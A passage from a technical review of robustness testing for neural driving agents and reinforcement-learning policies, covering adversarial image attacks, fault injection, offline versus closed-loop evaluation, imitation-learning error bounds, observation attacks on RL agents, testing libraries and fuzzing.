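At every simulation step, the agent receives an image from the front camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". Its network outputs waypoints, which are points in the image that the car should drive through. The software converts them into positions on the road, and an ordinary controller then sets the steering, throttle and brakes.

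ART has no wrapper for an agent like this, so the researchers loaded the network as a `PyTorchClassifier`, the wrapper for classifiers built in PyTorch. The program crashed at first because ART's attacks pass the model only an image, while this network also required the speed and the command. The researchers rewrote the function that computes the network's output so that it accepts only an image and reads the other two values from global variables. ART could then alter each camera image just before the agent used it, while the speed and the command stayed correct.

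The researchers chose four evasion attacks and left out adversarial patches, because placing a patch in the scene would have meant editing the simulated town. The white-box attacks were the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD, and NewtonFool, which uses gradients to lower the probability of the predicted class. The black-box attacks were HopSkipJump and Spatial Transformation, which shifts and rotates the image.

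The car drove four routes, two in the town where the agent had trained and two in a town new to it. In each town, one route had a single right turn and the other had several turns and crossings. A run counted as completed if the car arrived within the time the trip would take at 10 km/h. A run ended early if the car hit anything. Each attack had 30 runs per route, 120 in all.

| Attack on every frame | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
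|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 19 | 5 | 28 of 417 |
| Spatial Transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 | 26 of 420 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 | 162 of 339 |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 | 156 of 227 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 120 | 0 | none reached |

Under the Basic Iterative Method, the car turned right immediately in every run and left the road before reaching a traffic light. HopSkipJump and NewtonFool made the waypoints jump around, so the car wandered and often failed to turn sharply enough in bends.

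The effect of HopSkipJump varied greatly by route. On the single-turn route in the familiar town, the car completed 27 of 30 runs under attack, the same number as without an attack. On the hardest route, it completed four, compared with 15 without an attack. Piazzesi and colleagues note that most of the HopSkipJump crashes happened in bad weather, but the routes with several turns also had their own weather settings, so the results don't separate the effect of the route from that of the weather.

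The 120 runs also cover only a few traffic situations. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so other cars and pedestrians started from the same positions whenever a route was repeated. This hardly matters for an attack that crashed the car every time, but it makes the figures for HopSkipJump less certain.

### What a "misclassified" waypoint could mean

All four attacks require a correct class, but waypoints have no classes. Piazzesi and colleagues don't define any, so we can only infer what target the attacks used. A classifier wrapper normally treats a model's outputs as scores and takes the position of the largest one as the label. If it did the same with waypoints, the label would be the position of the largest coordinate.

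Suppose the network outputs five waypoints for a gentle right-hand bend, and their horizontal positions are 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.15, where 0 is the middle of the image and 1 is its right edge. A classification tool takes the index of the largest value as the label, which is 5 in this case. An attack that moved all five points to the right by 0.5 would send the car off the road, but the label would still be 5. On a straight road, the positions might be 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.011 and 0.010. Changing one waypoint by 0.002 is then enough to change the label, even though the car would drive on as before.

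If this reading is right, the attacks were optimizing a quantity only loosely related to dangerous driving. They could still cause crashes, because pushing one coordinate up and another down also moves the planned path. But a loss that measured how far the waypoints moved sideways would be a much better target, and an attack using it might well cause more crashes with smaller changes to the image.

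Spatial Transformation almost certainly failed because of its settings. The researchers allowed shifts of up to 80% of the image and rotations of up to 160°, but set the attack to try only one shift and one rotation, so it had a single combination to test. An extreme combination would have given the agent a nearly upside-down image with most of the road missing, and the agent could not have driven as steadily as it did. Most likely, the combination either left the image as it was or didn't change the label, so the attack returned the original image. If so, the 97 completed runs are equivalent to runs without an attack and don't show whether the agent can cope with a tilted camera.

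The Basic Iterative Method could change each pixel by up to 0.2. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is a fifth of the brightness range and more than six times the 8/255 common in tests of image classifiers. The experiment included no runs with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the direction of the change, which the attack calculates, and how much from its size.

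HopSkipJump has no budget, and the researchers gave it ten rounds to shrink its initial change instead of ART's default of 50. Stopping early leaves a larger change than necessary, which makes the attack look weak against a classifier but could make it look strong in a driving test, where a larger change may do more harm. The table therefore compares four particular configurations and shouldn't be read as a ranking of the attacks.

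### Faults in the agent's neurons and weights

The PyTorchFI tests needed no classes. At each simulation step, the researchers set a random neuron, one random neuron in every layer, or a random weight to a random value from a chosen range. They ran each setting five times on each of four routes. The totals below cover all four routes.

| What was replaced | Range of the new value | Completed, of 20 | Collisions |
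|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | −1,000 to 1,000 | 4 | 16 |
| One neuron | −10,000 to 10,000 | 0 | 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | −50 to 50 | 5 | 14 |
| One neuron in every layer | −100 to 100 | 0 | 20 |
| One weight | −1,000 to 1,000 | 16 | 3 |
| One weight | −10,000 to 10,000 | 16 | 4 |

With only five runs per route, the true completion rate on a route could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence) even if all five runs fail. Pooling the routes makes large differences easier to detect, and the gap between neuron faults and weight faults is too wide to be chance. But 16 completed runs out of 20 is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so a moderate effect of weight faults could easily have gone unnoticed. The fault tables also label the routes differently from the table of undisturbed runs, so the baseline is uncertain.

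The difference between neuron and weight faults is surprising, since one weight in a convolutional layer affects a whole feature map and one neuron is a single point in it. Piazzesi and colleagues suggest that the network has so many weights that it doesn't use all of them for a given image. Their method may also have contributed. PyTorchFI's function for picking a random weight didn't work with their setup, so they wrote a replacement, which drew only from filters numbered 0 to 60. ResNet-34, the image network inside the agent, has up to 512 filters in a layer, so most filters in its deeper layers were never tested. The researchers saw the car's path become unstable, so some of the weight faults did take effect.

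The single-neuron tests also used extreme values, a thousand to ten thousand times beyond PyTorchFI's default range of −1 to 1. A flipped exponent bit can produce numbers that large, but most bit flips don't. A cosmic-ray strike on a neuron's value would also last for one frame, not a whole drive, so the tests are closer to a permanent defect in a chip. They show that a single bad number can crash the car if it is large and keeps recurring, but they don't measure how often real hardware would produce one.

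Piazzesi and colleagues tested one agent in one simulator, and they acknowledge that other settings would have given significantly different results. They also consider the attacks very difficult to carry out on a real car at present, because the attacker would have to intercept each image between the camera and the computer, which are usually connected by cable. The experiment supports the two points they set out to show, that such an agent can fail under attacks designed for classifiers and that existing tools are enough to test it.

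### Whether errors on recorded images predict failures on the road

Running these attacks and faults on recorded images would take fewer resources, but it is useful only if errors on single images predict what the car will do.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested whether a network's steering error on recorded drives predicts how well it drives. They evaluated 45 networks at several stages of training, measuring each network's steering error and then letting it drive 25 trips in CARLA in a town it had not seen before. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in size, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Steering error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in driving success.

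Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first network usually turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A mistake like that lasts only a few frames, so it barely affects the average error over hours of driving.

Adding camera views raised the correlation more than changing the metric did. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30° to the left and right, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.77. These images resemble what the car would see after drifting off course, so they test whether the network can steer back. Changing the metric while keeping the single forward camera raised the correlation to 0.65 at most. The best metric divided steering into left, straight and right and counted how often the network chose the wrong one, which turns the control task back into a classification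 task.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that even this improvement doesn't carry over to harder driving. They repeated the comparison with 82 models on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km, and scored the models on distance covered and traffic offences committed. The left-straight-right metric had a correlation with driving quality of only 0.22. A related metric, which counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56, down from 0.64 in the earlier study. Part of that drop may come from the two studies scoring driving quality differently.

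Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. This raised the correlation to 0.69. They also optimised the weight of each error term, and if they did so on the same 82 models, that figure somewhat overstates the correlation. On a small remote-controlled car driving a longer outdoor route, a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted the overall driving score better than the new metric did.

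Ul Haq and colleagues give more direct figures than correlations across many models for someone who wants to know whether one model will leave its lane. They ran three steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios each. They called a result unacceptable if the average steering error reached 2.5° in open loop, or if the car strayed about a metre from the lane centre in closed loop. The two verdicts differed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios, depending on the network. The open-loop test missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures. In one missed failure, the steering error stayed below 1° on every frame, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

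The 2.5° threshold may explain some of these misses. The researchers chose it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car pointing 2.5° off course, but a steering error makes the car keep turning. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles would move about four metres sideways in that time if its front wheels were held 2.5° off. A stricter threshold would have caught more of the failures. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the threshold changed the counts but not their conclusion.

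### A replication that found the opposite

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella tried to replicate *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) but reached a different conclusion. They retrained two of the same networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of it. To make the networks fail, they added Hendrycks and Dietterich's image corruptions, such as fog and blur, while the car was moving.

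Their main objection to the earlier study was that it averaged steering errors over the whole drive, so a minute of good driving could hide the bad seconds before the car left the road. They therefore measured errors only in the three seconds before each failure. As the correct steering angle for each image, they used the angle from the most similar image in the training data. With these changes, the open-loop and closed-loop tests agreed in 94% and 100% of cases in the simulator, and in 83% and 86% on the physical car. When they averaged over the whole drive instead, the open-loop test missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other.

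Stocco and colleagues conclude that open-loop and closed-loop failures largely coincide. Their results show convincingly that a network usually makes large errors just before the car leaves the road, but they are much weaker support for replacing closed-loop tests. A tester can find the last three seconds before a failure only by letting the car drive until it fails, and the images from those seconds show positions the network steered into by itself. A recorded human drive doesn't contain these failures or positions. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the network makes its errors mostly on images that an open-loop dataset doesn't include.

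The reverse also happened on the physical car, where the steering error was above the limit although the car drove safely in four of 18 normal stretches for Autumn and five of 18 for Chauffeur. In one of these stretches, the network started to turn a few frames before the human had. In another, it steered fully to the right through a bend that the human had taken with a moderate angle. Neither is really a mistake, because more than one steering angle would have got the car around the track.

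### How small errors compound

The theory of imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert, explains why a low error rate on recorded data guarantees so little. Let $q$ be the probability that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, measured in the situations the expert reaches. This is an open-loop error rate. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

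$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + qT^2.$$

The square comes from assuming the worst about what happens after a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. The policy makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $q(1-q)^{t-1}$. If it never finds its way back, it pays for all the $T-t+1$ steps that are left. The expected cost is then

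$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(1-q)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \le \min(T,\; qT^2).$$

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in a ten-second drive, so $T = 100$. If it gets one decision in a thousand wrong, the tester would expect $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$ mistakes on recorded images. In closed loop, the sum above gives about 4.9 lost steps, and the upper bound is 10. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds doubles the expected mistakes on recorded images to 0.2, but raises the lost steps almost fourfold, to about 19.

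This is a worst case, though some problems do reach quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a policy trained with the logarithmic loss can keep the growth linear in $T$ if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent the expert exactly. This result concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs, so a tester who has only an ordinary error rate from recorded data still faces the quadratic bound.

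Steering may be worse than this, because a steering angle is continuous and a network never matches it exactly. According to Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself, if the learned policy is a smooth function that gives one action for each state. On a system they built to be difficult, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

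The proof shows that such systems exist, but not that a car on an ordinary road is one of them. Even in such systems, demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations help, as do policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone can't solve the problem.

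### How feedback corrects errors

The quadratic bound assumes that the car never gets back on course, but drivers correct small deviations all the time. Ross and colleagues have a second bound for this case. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uqT.$$

If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of five steps, the ten-second drive has an expected extra cost of at most $5 \times 0.001 \times 100 = 0.5$, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. But $q$ is now the error rate in the situations that the learned policy itself reaches, which a recording of the expert can't supply. The sideways cameras were so useful to Codevilla and colleagues because they provided a rough substitute for those situations.

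A simplified model of lane-keeping shows how the same steering error can be harmless or disastrous. Let $d_t$ be the car's distance from the lane centre at step $t$, and $e_t$ the extra distance that an error adds:

$$d_{t+1} = k\,d_t + e_t.$$

The number $k$ describes how well the policy corrects itself. With $k = 0.9$, the policy removes a tenth of the deviation at every step. A single 2 cm error shrinks to 0.2 cm in 22 steps, and errors that alternate 2 cm left and 2 cm right never take the car more than 2 cm from the centre. If every error is 2 cm to the right, the car settles 20 cm off centre. With $k = 1$, the policy corrects nothing, and the same steady error moves the car two metres in 100 steps. With $k = 1.05$, the deviation grows by 5% at every step, and a single 2 cm error becomes 2.6 metres in 100 steps.

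An average steering error can't distinguish these cases, because it ignores both $k$ and the direction of the errors. Codevilla and colleagues expected direction to matter for the same reason, and tried a metric that adds up errors over consecutive frames so that opposite ones cancel. But it predicted driving performance no better than the plain average, perhaps because it also ignores $k$.

Some of the tested policies drove well despite larger errors. In the town used for training, a network trained to minimise absolute error had a mean squared error 20% higher than one trained to minimise squared error, yet it completed 96% of its trips, compared with 84% for the other network.

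The attacks in Florence fit the same pattern. The Basic Iterative Method pushed the car to the right on every run, and the car completed none of them. HopSkipJump made the waypoints change direction constantly, so some of its errors probably cancelled out and the agent had time to correct others. Every successful HopSkipJump search ends with an image that has a different label, so a tester counting changed labels on recorded images would have measured a very high success rate, but on the easiest route the car completed no fewer runs than it did without the attack.

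## Tools that attack the observations of a policy

The attacks in Florence required a correct class, which a driving agent doesn't have. Researchers faced the same problem in 2017, when they first attacked policies trained by reinforcement learning, and solved it by treating the policy's preferred action as the correct class.

### The preferred action as a label

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to agents that play four Atari video games from screen images. At each step, such a policy gives every possible action a probability. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained policy plays well, so they used its most probable action as the label in the loss:

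$$a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid x), \qquad J(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x).$$

The attack changes the image so that this action becomes less likely.

DQN, one of the three training methods they tested, needed an adjustment. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value $Q(x,a)$. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the attack only, the researchers converted the values into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(x,a)}$, which change smoothly.

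"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" reports a closed-loop test in which every frame of live games was attacked and the return measured. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 of the brightness range cut the return by half or more. Such a change disappears if the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format, where brightness moves in steps of about 0.004, so an adversary would have to alter the numbers inside the computer after the camera has captured the image. Larger changes to a few pixels cut the return even more. In Pong, for example, this kind of attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

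Attacks computed on one policy also lowered the return of other policies trained for the same game, though by less. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos (2017) independently reported that small perturbations fool a Pong agent.

### Why a changed action may cost nothing

An attack that changes a classifier's correct label always causes an error, but one that changes a policy's action may not lower its score. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Pong. Moving the paddle the wrong way for one frame has no effect on the score while the ball is far away, but doing so just before the ball arrives loses the point.

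They therefore attack only at steps where the policy has a strong preference, which they measure as

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, then $c$, the gap between the highest and lowest, is 0.03 and the attacker waits. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, then $c$ is 0.87 and the attacker alters the image to make the agent take its least preferred action. In five Atari games, this method did as much damage as attacking every frame, with a quarter as many attacks. The method relies on the policy's confidence as a sign of how much the choice of action matters, which is reasonable for a well-trained agent but still a guess.

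Changing the agent's action at every step can even protect it. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid with a goal worth +1 and a trap worth −1. The best and worst routes both pass through the same cell and move right from it. An attack that always steers the agent away from its preferred action makes it less likely to move right there, which keeps it away from the trap as well as the goal. To get the lowest return, the adversary has to leave the agent alone in that cell and mislead it later.

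Lin and colleagues' second attack used planning to steer the agent toward a state of the attacker's choice. They trained a model to predict future frames, sampled 2,000 possible action sequences and looked for one that would end near that state. They altered the next image so that the agent took the first action of that sequence, and then they planned again. The agent reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time.

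### Adversaries that learn to lower the return

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the strongest possible attack on a policy's observations. It uses a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the tuple $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$, where $p$ is the transition function and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This adds $B(s)$ to the ordinary Markov decision process. $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is $s$, such as all those within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. The policy acts on the false observation, but the environment continues from the true state. For example, a false GPS reading doesn't change a car's position, but it may cause the policy to steer the car into a wall.

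For a fixed policy $\pi$, the lowest value that an adversary can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the adversary can choose between two false images. One makes a car brake, which earns no reward now and leads to a state worth 10, for a total of 0 + 9 = 9. The other makes the car drift towards the edge of the road, which earns the usual reward of 1 but leads to a state worth 2, for a total of 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. The adversary should choose the drift because its total is lower, even though braking loses more reward at this step.

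When there are few states, a computer can solve this equation directly. For larger problems, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, treating the policy as part of the environment. At each step, the adversary's network receives the true state and outputs a change to it. The program clips this change to the budget and passes the altered observation to the policy. When the policy earns a reward $r$, the adversary earns $-r$. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. It needs no gradients from the policy but must run the policy many times.

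They compared it with other attacks on four simulated walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

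MAD changes the policy's action as much as possible, which makes it the most similar of these attacks to an attack on a classifier. Robust Sarsa first learns to estimate the return that follows each action, then looks for observations that lead the policy to an action with a low estimated return. On Ant, random noise reduced the return by about 7% and MAD reduced it by 69%, while SA-RL made the robot walk backwards. The last two columns give the best result from several settings, which somewhat favours those two attacks, but the gap between them and MAD is large on every robot.

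The 2021 paper also shows that a policy can be fragile without any neural network. In a small grid world, the agent followed the best policy, stored in a table, while an adversary misreported its position by one cell. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap. Defences borrowed from classification make a network's output less sensitive to small input changes, but they can't repair a policy that relies too heavily on its observations. In the same grid, a policy that remembered earlier observations avoided almost all the damage.

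The 2020 paper does offer a guarantee for policies whose actions change little. The loss of value under the strongest adversary is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in size and $D$ is the most that a false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities. In practice the guarantee is weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a shift of one percentage point, it allows a loss of about $198\,R_{\max}$. Since values can only lie between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $100\,R_{\max}$, the largest conceivable loss is $200\,R_{\max}$. The formula is more useful as a reason to train policies with a small $D$.

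SA-RL struggles with images because the adversary has to choose a change for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents PA-AD, an attack with two parts. One part learns by reinforcement learning how the policy's action should change, and the other uses gradients to find an image that causes that change. An Atari image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, but the games have at most 18 actions, so the learning problem becomes much smaller. However, the attacker needs access to the policy's weights.

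An adversary could alter a policy's actions instead of its observations. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) expect this to be harder because the policy still sees the true state and can correct the error at the next step.

### Support in existing libraries

In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024, since updated), Schott, Delas and colleagues found that CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks were mainly designed for supervised learning and need adapting for policies. They also write that ART has no attacks specific to reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, ART's module index lists no policy wrapper.

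The survey lists two libraries for testing the robustness of reinforcement learning, and calls both young and less mature than the general ones. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) mostly varies the physics of MuJoCo tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is broader. It collects more than 60 tasks, from walking robots to robot hands and kitchens, and adds "disruptors" at each point of the control loop. One disruptor alters the observed state or reward, another alters the action before it reaches the environment, and a third changes the environment itself, for instance by lengthening a robot's torso or adding wind. Each can act at every step, once per episode or at other intervals, though not every task supports every disruptor.

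The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and any algorithm can serve as the adversary. Gu and colleagues include a language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and writes a false state for the agent. The reward disruptor is relevant only during training, since a finished policy doesn't use rewards to choose its actions.

### RoAd-RL

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a library, released in June 2026, organised much like the classification libraries. It has four interchangeable parts. A Policy turns an observation into an action. An Attack takes an observation and the policy and returns an altered observation. A Defense alters the observation again before it reaches the policy, without access to the policy. A Metric turns a set of finished episodes into a number. A tester can write a new attack or defence without changing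 the rest, and the library works with agents from Stable-Baselines3, a popular collection of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

The main metric summarises performance over a range of budgets. If $G(\varepsilon)$ is the average return under attack and $G_0$ is the return of the same agent without attack or defence, the score is

$$\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} G(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}\, G_0}.$$

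A score of 1 means no loss. The benchmark uses budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Suppose an agent's returns at these budgets are 250, 240, 220, 180 and 100. If straight lines join these points, the area under them is 8.875. Without an attack, the area would be 0.05 × 250 = 12.5. The score is therefore 8.875 / 12.5 = 0.71, even though the agent loses 60% of its return at the largest budget.

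Comparing scores between tasks is risky because a return, unlike a classifier's accuracy, has no natural zero. If the designer of this task had added 200 points to every episode, the agent would behave the same, but its score would rise to 0.84. If $G_0$ is close to zero, the score can take almost any value.

Mohan and colleagues trained six agents, using three algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on each of two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving a car through traffic (Highway). They tested each agent with every combination of four attack settings (no attack, FGSM, PGD, and JSMA, which alters only a few features) and eight defence settings, including no defence, for a total of 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 40 episodes with each of three random seeds at each of the five budgets, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

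| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

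PGD did the most damage to the SAC lander, and smoothing, which averages the last three observations, recovered about 40% of the loss. Several other defences did far more damage than the attacks. The detector replaces any observation it flags with the last one it accepted, so false alarms presumably leave the lander flying on old data. Feature squeezing rounds each number to one of 16 levels, which may be harmless in a photograph but removes a lot of information from an observation of only eight numbers.

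The paper's abstract states that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". That holds for most of the LunarLander results, but on Highway smoothing roughly halved the return of the SAC agent, which the attacks had not harmed.

Both PPO agents are poor test cases. The LunarLander agent had learned so little that Mohan and colleagues describe it as near a random baseline, and its scores range from −16.7 to 1.884. The Highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence shown. Some of those defences distort observations enough to ruin the SAC agent's performance, so the Highway PPO agent probably does the same thing whatever it observes, like the steering network that always goes straight.

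The attacks on the two remaining algorithms also have different limits. Those on DQN limit the change to each number in the observation, while those on SAC limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. Highway observations have 25 numbers, so changing each by 0.05 gives a total change of length $0.05 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.25$, five times the limit for SAC. The SAC agent may seem robust partly because the attacks on it were allowed smaller changes.

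FGSM hurt the DQN lander more than PGD did, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step is enough to cross into a region where the agent acts differently. The default step size may also explain the result, because PGD takes ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and reaches the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction. This may also be another case of an attack that changes more actions without lowering the return.

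All three attacks in RoAd-RL raise a loss on the current observation, and none optimizes over future steps. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a policy would withstand a determined adversary. The three seeds vary the test episodes for what appears to be a single trained agent of each kind, so the differences between algorithms could be differences between individual agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, trained 21 agents per setting for their 2021 comparison of defences and reported the one with median robustness.

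### advrl

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) introduced advrl, a library that contains the attacks that target return. It includes random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD, and an attack that uses the value estimates an agent learned during training. It also has seven training methods, six of them designed to produce robust policies.

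This tool was written partly because of problems in the older code. The published program for one robust training method searches for the observation that changes the policy's action most. The search starts from the true observation, where the gradient is zero, as it is in an attack on a steering network with squared error. The program adds random noise to get the search moving, but a bug made the noise nearly vanish when the budget was small. Most later projects built on this code and inherited the bug.

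A learned adversary has to be trained, and bad training settings produce a weak one. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defended agents, and the strongest 5% of combinations differed greatly from agent to agent. A tester who reuses settings that worked on another agent may therefore overestimate the new agent's robustness. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 learned adversaries: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200.

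An attack that is optimal in theory can be weaker in practice than other attacks. One Walker2d agent earned a reward of 5,781 without attack. The best of the 600 SA-RL attackers reduced this only to 4,701, while Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,624. Across the 18 combinations of training method and robot, Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack in ten, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. A tester should therefore run several attacks, as with classifiers.

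Averages over attackers can hide a disaster, so advrl's developers recommend looking at the worst ones. If $G_{(1)} \le G_{(2)} \le \dots \le G_{(N)}$ are an agent's returns against $N$ attackers, the conditional value at risk is the mean of the lowest share $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} G_{(i)}.$$

The choice of $\alpha$ can change which training method ranks higher. On Walker2d, the researchers' own method, Advis, did better than an older method, SA-Reg, for $\alpha$ up to 0.02, and worse above that. Advis's lowest return was 2,155, compared with 401 for SA-Reg, but without an attack Advis earned 4,627 and SA-Reg earned 6,129.

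Advis had the best worst-case result on all three robots tested. The researchers tuned every training method partly on its results against the full set of attackers, then reported results against those same attackers, so all the figures probably overstate performance a little.

Testing with learned attackers takes a lot of computation. Running them against the six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot, or roughly eight weeks on a single core for each method. These robots observe only 11 to 17 numbers at each step, whereas training an attacker against a policy that drives from camera images would require rendering an image at every step.

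## Tools that search for situations in which a policy fails

The attacks on policies described so far falsify what the policy observes. A policy can also fail when its observations are correct, if an episode begins in a situation it can't handle. Several tools search for such situations. Most are fuzzers, which run a system on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail.

### Starting states as test inputs

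The test input is now a list of numbers that describes how an episode begins. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 numbers, some of which describe the terrain, for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. It uses 66 for a driving agent in CARLA, which set the route, the weather, the car's state and the positions of other vehicles. The tool sets up the environment, lets the policy run without interference, and evaluates the whole episode.

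Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) change only the start of a drive in *MDPFuzz*, because consecutive states have to fit together and altering a few frames in the middle could produce a drive that can't happen. They also found that isolated wrong actions rarely cause an accident. In 1,000 ten-second drives, they forced the car to steer fully left or fully right on randomly chosen frames. No drive ended in a collision when they changed one frame in 100, and 11.5% did when they changed half. Many of these random errors probably cancelled out, so a well-timed attack could do far more damage.

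### The fuzzing loop

Pang and colleagues' tool, MDPFuzz, repeats five steps:

1. Pick a starting state, known as a seed, from a pool.
2. Mutate it by adding small random numbers, for instance to make an obstacle slightly taller.
3. Run the policy from the new start until the episode ends.
4. Apply the test oracle, such as whether the robot fell.
5. Record any failure, and add the new start to the pool if it looks promising.

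Fuzzers for policies differ mainly in their criteria for a promising test case. MDPFuzz keeps a new starting state if it lowers the return or leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states. It also selects a seed more often if a small change to it has a large effect on the return. If nudging one seed lowers the return from 280 to 275 and nudging another lowers it from 280 to 190, MDPFuzz would pick the second more often, because the policy seems less stable there.

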